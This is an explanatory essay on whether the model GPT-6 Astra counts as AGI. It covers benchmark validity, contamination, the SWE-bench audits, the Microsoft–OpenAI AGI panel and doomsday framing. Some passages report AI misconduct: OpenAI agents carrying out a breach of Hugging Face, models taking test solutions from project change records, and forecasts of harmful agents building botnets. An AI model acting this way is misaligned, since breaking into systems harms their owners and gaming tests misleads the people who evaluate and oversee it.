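The most impressive independent result came in October, from a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics called TheoPhysEval. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the test's creators as saying that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialities would need much longer. Astra worked without human hints in Codex, OpenAI's software for AI agents, where it could search the literature and write programs. It solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

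Few physicists could match that across so many topics. But TheoPhysEval supplies clearly stated problems that are known to have answers, so it does not test the ability to choose a good question, which is often the hardest part of research.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society compared the evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence over several decades. Many of them are very different from a modern benchmark:

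- **The Lovelace Test:** a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it.
- **The Wozniak Coffee Test:** a robot must go into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee.
- **The Robot Student Test:** a robot must enrol at a university, take the same classes as people and earn a degree.
- **The Nilsson Employment Test:** machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay.

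According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the comparison separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities with no comparable evidence. The direct tests include ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's benchmarks of mathematics, computer use and office work. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. It is reasonable to expect Astra to do at least as well in conversation as GPT-4.5, which passed Jones and Bergen's version of the Turing test, but this is an inference, not a test result.

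The AGI Society describes only evaluations of Astra's work on a computer, so they give no direct evidence about whether it could pass the Coffee Test or the physical parts of the Robot Student Test. A definition of AGI limited to cognitive tasks might not require either, though finding the coffee in a stranger's kitchen is partly a cognitive problem.

The AGI Society concludes that the published evidence does not yet justify calling Astra AGI. This is weaker than concluding that Astra is not AGI, because we do not know whether Astra would fail a test it has not taken.

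The AGI Society also warns against giving Astra credit for what other models have done. In the same week as Brockman's and Huang's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how fluids move. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof. Astra translated it into a formal language and verified it. If the proof is correct, it is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

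### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

One item in the comparison is a bet that Gary Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They chose ten tasks and agreed that AI systems able to do eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. In shortened form, the tasks in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, are:

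1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
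5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
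10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide. Developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

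No panel has confirmed that AI can do any of the ten tasks. On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them. A few days later he put Astra's total at one or two, according to Business Today. That is at least six short of the threshold, but Marcus is betting on a low total, and the judges might be more generous.

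Astra is most likely to succeed at the video games and the mathematical proofs. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is good evidence that it can learn simple new games, but commercial games are longer and more varied. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof was much harder than most such jobs, but it was only one proof, and Marcus and Brundage propose that a system should formalise the proofs in 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

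The threshold of eight is too high for AGI as most people understand it. A machine that could do everything on the list except write prize-worthy books and screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries would score only seven. It could still do almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, because hardly anyone can do those three. The tasks that involve understanding films and novels are more useful for deciding whether AGI exists, since Marcus and Brundage chose them as things one might expect an ordinary adult to do. If Astra cannot follow a film that most adults can follow, that is strong evidence that it is not AGI.

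### Open-ended work

Before Astra's release, Marcus argued that success in mathematics would not carry over to everything else. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he argues that mathematics and programming are special because developers can generate huge numbers of practice problems and check the answers automatically. Nobody can check a military strategy that way. If he is right, the tests that are easiest to score will make AI look more general than it is.

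Astra's results fit this pattern fairly well. It scored 98% on physics problems with definite answers and did much worse on office work. ARC-AGI-3 fits less well, because Astra had to learn rules it hadn't been told, and Marcus himself was impressed by the models it built of the games. He wrote that the key question was how robust this ability is.

None of these tests covers open-ended research. To test that directly, evaluators would give an AI agent a broad research question, leave it to plan and carry out the work, and ask experts in the field whether they would accept the result.

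An agent could get every technical step right and still fail such a test by choosing an uninformative experiment or drawing the wrong conclusion from a good one. A benchmark that scores only the technical steps would not detect these errors. ARC Prize is now exploring how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation.

### Models released since Astra

By late November, GPT-6 Astra was no longer OpenAI's newest model. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the rankings of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

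Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with an Elo rating of 1527, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. The tenth model had a rating of 1501, so users would be expected to prefer Gemini's answer to that model's only about 54% of the time. In a separate ranking for building web pages, GPT-6 Astra had 1764 and GPT-6.2 Astra had 1761, a gap well within the margin of error.

Arena votes record which answers people prefer, so they are poor evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job or finish a long project. A newer model could be much better than Astra at both and still gain very little on Arena, because most people could not see the improvement in a single answer.

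## What would count as evidence

Arena's rankings show that a model can score well on a test that has little to do with general intelligence. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers say it does. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

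A test can lack construct validity even if its questions are sound. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do very well on the test and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

### Why a high score can mislead

The best-known problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train LLMs on much of the public web, so they can include a test by accident. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it, which some commercial models could do. Knowing a subject doesn't help someone guess the exact wording of a wrong answer, so the models had probably seen the questions before. Landgrebe and Smith also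 cite a review of 55 studies, which found that no method of detecting contamination works consistently. Outsiders can therefore rarely be sure that a high score is free of contamination, although most may be.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. According to Landgrebe and Smith, some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, and published only the best result. This raises scores even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating about 10 points up or down (a standard deviation of 10). The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

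Even with no leaks and full reporting, a test becomes less informative once developers aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern stated the general version, now called Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer could train a model on thousands of practice problems in the style of a benchmark, and the model's score would then rise faster than its general ability. The model might still learn something from the practice, as students learn some mathematics from old exam papers, but the score would not show how much.

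### Two faulty coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code as it was before a human fixed it. It writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by removing faulty problems from an older benchmark, and companies widely used it to show their models' progress.

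Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

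Most of these faults made the scores too low. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. For example, one description mentioned a single bug, but the tests covered three.

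The 59.4% is a share of only part of the benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit.

Contamination made the scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three recalled details of some problems or their human-written fixes, sometimes word for word. A score of 80% therefore doesn't show how much the faulty tests lowered it or how much memory raised it.

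OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Of the 731 public tasks, AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken (27.4%), and experienced engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the test, since a flawed test gives a company another explanation for scores that have stopped rising. But the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's higher figure also includes tasks that were too easy because their tests would accept an incomplete fix. Its engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and excluding those tasks lowers their total to about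 25%.

The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the 80 points must come from broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of these points, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

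Low scores on a faulty test are no more trustworthy than high ones. Landgrebe and Smith take the gap between early scores of about 23% on SWE-bench Pro and scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified as a sign of contamination, though they acknowledge that the newer tasks were harder. They do not mention that the top score on Pro later reached 80.3%, or that many of its tasks were broken. They do accept that when a compromised benchmark fails to show that an ability is present, this does not show that the ability is absent.

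### How one result moves two people differently

People who agree about a test result can still disagree about what it shows. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, explains why. If *G* means that a model is AGI, the probability of *G* after the model passes a test is

P(*G* | pass) = P(pass | *G*) × P(*G*) / [P(pass | *G*) × P(*G*) + P(pass | not *G*) × P(not *G*)].

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same definition of AGI and both think there is a 20% chance that a new model meets it. They agree that an AGI would pass a certain test 90% of the time. But Ana thinks a system that is not AGI would pass 10% of the time, while Ben, who has read about contamination, thinks it would pass 60% of the time. These numbers are invented.

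| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is AGI, before the test | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that an AGI would pass | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a system that is not AGI would pass | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that the model is AGI, if it passes | 69% | 27% |
| Chance that the model is AGI, if it fails | 3% | 6% |

Ana thinks an AGI is nine times as likely to pass the test as another system, so a pass changes her mind. Ben thinks it is only one and a half times as likely, so a pass barely changes his. Neither is unreasonable. To settle their disagreement, they should find out how often systems that are clearly not AGI pass the test, instead of arguing about the model's score.

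The example also shows how faults in a test weaken it as evidence. Contamination makes a system that is not AGI more likely to pass, and broken questions make a real AGI less likely to pass. If both become equally likely to pass, the result is not evidence either way.

More tests add much evidence only if they are independent. If the model passed five independent tests like this one, Ben's probability that it is AGI would rise from 20% to about 65%. But if all five tests had leaked into the training data, the later passes would add very little to the first. A single test with new questions, written by outsiders and kept private, might provide more evidence. Ben might lower his estimate of the chance that a model without AGI would pass from 60% to 15%, and one pass would then raise his probability that the model is AGI from 20% to 60%.

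No test result can persuade someone who gives AGI a zero probability of being possible, because evidence multiplies that probability and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If a machine passes a test, they will conclude that the test was too easy. Landgrebe and Smith would need to at least slightly doubt their proof that AGI is impossible before any evidence could count against it.

### What each view rules out

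The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must rule out something we could observe. The claim that AGI already exists should rule out widespread failure at simple, unfamiliar tasks. But unless Chen and colleagues say how many exceptions "almost all" allows, they can treat every failure as one.

People who claim that artificial general intelligence already exists could agree in advance to a test that might prove them wrong. For example, testers might write 200 new tasks that at least 90% of adults can do, including some that take several weeks. Defenders of the claim could agree to withdraw it if the model fails more than 20 tasks, or nearly all the tasks of one important kind, such as those that require learning on the job. An inability to learn from a month's work would then refute the claim, while a single mistake about a picture would do it little harm.

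People who say "not yet" have to name the result that would change their minds, and several have. Marcus has his ten-task bet, and Hendrycks and colleagues have published a scoring system with a pass mark of 100%. Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either result would suggest that AGI may be close, but wouldn't prove that it had arrived, because a system could do either and still be poor at other work.

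A sceptic who says only that LLMs lack "real understanding" has not said what test result would count as evidence. Hassabis's demand for continual learning is easier to test. Researchers could put an AI system and several new employees in the same unfamiliar job for three months and compare how much each improves.

People who say AGI is impossible have to name a task that no machine will ever do. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests that resist optimisation. But in the same essay they say they are confident that nobody can design a test that detects reliability in changing conditions without becoming a target of optimisation. If they are right, the tests in their prediction cannot exist, and they could dismiss any success as the product of optimisation. They should instead predict that no machine will ever do a particular task that ordinary people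 can do, such as running a small shop in an unfamiliar town for a year.

Evidence could count against even the view that the question has no definite answer. If a machine met every serious definition of AGI, from Chen and colleagues' to Gartner's, nobody would need to choose among them to conclude that AGI exists.

### Have people moved the goalposts?

There is sometimes a good reason to replace a test once a machine has passed it, although enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of inventing a harder one each time. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. Its victory showed that chess was a bad test of general intelligence, so dropping it was the right response to the evidence.

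Dropping a test only because a machine has passed it is suspicious. Any new standard for general intelligence should be one that most adults would meet and older machines such as Deep Blue would not.

The charge of retreating fits Landgrebe and Smith fairly well. In 2019 they relied on machines' inability to hold an open-ended conversation, and in 2026 they rely on unfamiliar sequences of tokens. The charge does not fit ARC Prize, which said from the start that a full score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. It also does not fit Marcus's bet, because he judged Astra in September 2026 by the list from December 2024. But his standard is too high, since hardly any adult could do eight of the ten tasks.

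Sceptics make the opposite charge, that enthusiasts weaken the definition of AGI until their products meet it. Mint's *How OpenAI’s Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles* calls the definition "increasingly fluid". But Willison found that the definition in OpenAI's Charter had stayed the same since at least March 2019. The profit threshold OpenAI reportedly agreed with Microsoft was not clearly a lower standard than the Charter's, because a machine could do most jobs and still lose money. Brockman, however, did not apply either standard to Astra.

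Forrester fixed its criteria in advance but set them too low. Chen and colleagues' standard passes the check, because most adults would meet it and Deep Blue would not. Their evidence that today's models meet the standard is weak, because it comes mostly from the kind of benchmark that OpenAI found faulty.

### What a convincing test would need

Much of the evidence for AGI would be stronger if testers followed seven rules.

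1. They publish the definition, the scoring rule and the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they can choose whichever way of combining the scores gives the answer they want.

2. They use tasks the system has not seen. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping the tasks private and varying their format, so that a system cannot succeed by learning the habits of one kind of question. Sarma and colleagues suggest replacing the questions every month or generating them during the test.

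3. Someone independent of the developer checks the tasks and runs the test. This matters even more when the tasks are private, because nobody else can look for broken ones.

4. They compare the system with a stated group of people who do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had any human comparison.

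5. They run each task several times and report how much the results vary. A system that succeeds in 80% of attempts will look perfect if testers publish only its best run, but it will succeed five times in a row only about a third of the time. Just 16% of the reviewed benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

6. They test one system throughout, with a harness and tools fixed beforehand, so that nobody can add together the achievements of different models or set-ups.

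7. They check the system's results in real work. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Some of these rules conflict, because real work is hard to keep private and to repeat under identical conditions. A company cannot give the same difficult negotiation to an AI system and 100 people, and by the time a six-month project ends, the developer will probably have replaced the system. Testers will therefore need both controlled tests, which can show why a system fails, and workplace trials, which show whether it can do the job. Burnell and colleagues also recommend combining the two.

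ARC-AGI-3 follows several of these rules, but not the one about real work. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the benchmarks for four important abilities: learning, attention, social skills and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Sceptics' most common objection is that AI cannot learn on the job, so a good test of learning would probably do more to settle the dispute than another test of mathematics.

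### Who decides, and who gains

The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI provided for an expert panel to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI. This official procedure was in place for a few months.

A lot of money depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would keep its exclusive right to offer direct access to OpenAI's models until AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI.

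OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, although Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and so would have shared in its gains. It made sense to leave the verdict to a panel of outside experts, but the companies did not announce who would choose them or what definition of AGI they would use. Only OpenAI could start the process, so if it had preferred to wait, the panel would have had nothing to verify, even if every outside expert thought AGI existed.

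These terms apparently no longer hold. Willison records that in February 2026 the two companies said their definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. But OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor the panel when it announced the amended terms in April. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agrees with Willison that the AGI clause is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel is gone and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

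According to The Decoder, which cites The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft thought this might break their contract. They do not seem to have found a better way to recognise AGI that led them to drop the panel.

A court is unlikely to take the panel's place. Mint reports that OpenAI's interpretation of AGI is central to Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial the day after the companies announced the new terms. But the court has to decide whether OpenAI kept its promises, not whether a machine can learn almost any job.

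That leaves the judgement mostly to companies, analysts and critics who have something to gain from it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and charities fund continuous testing by organisations outside the leading AI companies, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. These testers would still depend on the companies for access to new models, so they would need an agreement that lets them publish unfavourable results.

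## How doomsday framings shape public discussion

The claim that AI might destroy humanity reaches even people who never read benchmark reports. Doomsday framing means presenting general AI mainly through the catastrophe it might cause. Critics say this framing makes AGI seem real or near, advertises the companies that build AI, draws attention away from the harm AI already does, and leads people to dismiss every warning. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

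### From the extinction statement to the warnings of 2026

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention AGI or explain how AI might cause extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two routes that people usually have in mind. Someone might use AI to make a weapon, such as a deadly new virus, or AI might pursue goals that conflict with human survival and resist attempts to stop it. Only the second route usually assumes AGI or superintelligence.

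The warnings of 2026 were longer and more specific. In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could cause civilisation-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He predicted that within six to twelve months, powerful AI agents with harmful goals could build lasting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The essay only partly fits the definition of doomsday framing, because this damage, though disastrous, would fall far short of extinction, and because the essay opens with the diseases AI might cure.

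The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 fits it even less. It launched with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later had 1,224. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation, not a change of pace now.

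Some news coverage was more alarming than the letter, which asked for the ability to slow AI development rather than an actual slowdown. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described "a chilling consensus".

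Coverage can also make events sound milder than they were. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, not a partner in it, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the breach as unintended behaviour by an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face".

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023, gave the bluntest of these warnings. After a closed-door briefing for members of Congress in September, he said they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

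### Does it make general AI seem real or near?

Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible, call it "extreme hyperboly" to say that mankind is building the tools of its own destruction. They think this fear starts when people see benchmark scores rise and conclude that AGI is approaching. If they are right, the fear results from believing in AGI rather than causing that belief.

Fear could still strengthen the belief. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, suggests that such language may make hypothetical minds seem vivid. It adds that researchers don't yet know whether this affects people's fears about the future.

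*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. In two of its experiments, people who had read headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Doomsday headlines can therefore make AI seem more powerful. But none of the 19 outcomes measured was a belief about whether AGI exists or when it will arrive. A reader might well conclude that today's AI could help someone make a virus and still not think that this AI is AGI.

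Fear may also make people prefer to think AGI is impossible. Chen and colleagues, who believe AGI exists, argue that fear distorts people's judgement of it.

Warnings can also mislead when reporters mix up the terms. NDTV Profit quotes Hinton as saying that predictions used to put superintelligence 30 or 50 years away and that many researchers now say "only a few years". Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports this as a remark about AGI. Superintelligence is the higher standard, so if it is a few years away, AGI is at most that far away and could already exist. Mint's readers would not learn that Hinton's remark leaves this possibility open. This is one article about one remark, so it doesn't show how common the confusion is.

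Some of the urgent language is deliberate. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis ended a presentation at Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means a time when AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict what will follow. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis called such terms "a little bit provocative" and said he used them partly to create urgency among governments, economists and the public. But he told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand and that he had wanted to be "authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI".

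Both explanations can be true. A doctor who believes a patient is in danger may choose a frightening word to make him stop smoking. But Hassabis's admission is a good reason to ignore his tone and look at his forecasts. He also told Axios that his economist friends, who were among the people he was trying to persuade, were still not taking AI seriously enough.

### Are the warnings advertisements?

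In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a post on a personal blog, Trent (2026) writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, and "it is called 'existential risk.'" People who see such warnings as marketing usually reason that an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of doing a company's accounts. Quartz made the point more mildly, saying that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement".

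Critics rely heavily on timing. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. Trent also points out that Anthropic had published a report on the misuse of Claude days earlier. On this reading, even disclosing misuse is advertising, because a company that admits its model helped criminals also shows customers how capable the model is.

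Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better argument, which does not depend on Amodei being insincere. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and tells investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. In his summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei is "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He concludes that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and that outside monitors will have little effect unless the government can punish companies that ignore them. This is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but it does not show that his warnings are false.

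#### Evidence that the fears are sincere

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He also notes that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

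Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, who now runs a small nonprofit, said there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

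These cases are strong evidence that the fear is sincere and did not begin as a sales technique. The warnings may still have commercial value, since a belief that Amodei held in 2013 could help his company in 2026.

#### Would fear sell shares?

Warnings would not obviously help a company sell its shares. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports speculation that Anthropic would have to amend its filing after Amodei's essay, and says the banks handling the sale could lower their valuation or postpone the sale. Altman said OpenAI would not list that year because the safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". This was partly a jab at a competitor, since OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, replied that "the market knows how to price risk".

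A company about to list its shares also has a legal reason to describe the dangers of its product. John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia Law School, told the newspaper that disclosing the risks limits Anthropic's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. Warnings issued before a listing may therefore be meant to protect the company from lawsuits, whether or not they attract buyers.

Swoboda and colleagues looked at the broader claim that talk of extinction brings in investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings had caused this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it would have made both investors more interested and other people more afraid.

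The claim that fear of AI helps sell it rests on anecdotes about when warnings were issued and guesses about why. Researchers could test it by comparing how investors and customers respond to a warning with how they respond to an ordinary product launch.

Alexander says the most popular suspicion is that AI companies call the technology too dangerous for most companies to handle in the hope that governments will allow only a few large ones to build it. He rejects this explanation. But a rule can protect large companies whatever the motives behind their warnings, so lawmakers should check how much it would cost a small competitor to comply.

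#### What outsiders have confirmed

A company's motive for disclosing an incident matters less when other people can check what happened. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach independently and reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders invited Ajeya Cotra, one of the breach's investigators, to speak at the briefing alongside Hinton.

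People can agree that the breach happened and still disagree about how to interpret it. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether the year's hacks came from uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". A company might prefer the first explanation, because a machine too clever to contain sounds more impressive than a badly secured test. Unlike the breach, Amodei's forecast about botnets can't be confirmed yet, so readers have to judge it by his reasons and should take his interests into account.

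### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Before ChatGPT became famous, experts interviewed for the study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories of superintelligence might distract the public from more pressing problems. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called the extinction story a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems, such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

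Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in steps. Talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second step of the argument is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both steps. The signatories of the 2023 statement included academics, politicians and philanthropists as well as executives. Even if warnings brought in more investment, some of the money could pay for work on present problems.

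The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. He is right that the two concerns are compatible, but attention is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends its only free afternoon on extinction has no time left to discuss faulty software that denies people welfare payments. Researchers have to measure whether one concern actually displaces the other.

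#### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

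Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that these ratings might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

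The table shows how ratings differed between people who read about existential risks and the control group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because testing many hypotheses makes flukes more likely. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

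| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
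| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Of the seven ratings of immediate risks in the table, six rose and one fell. If doomsday headlines distracted people from these risks, the ratings should have fallen.

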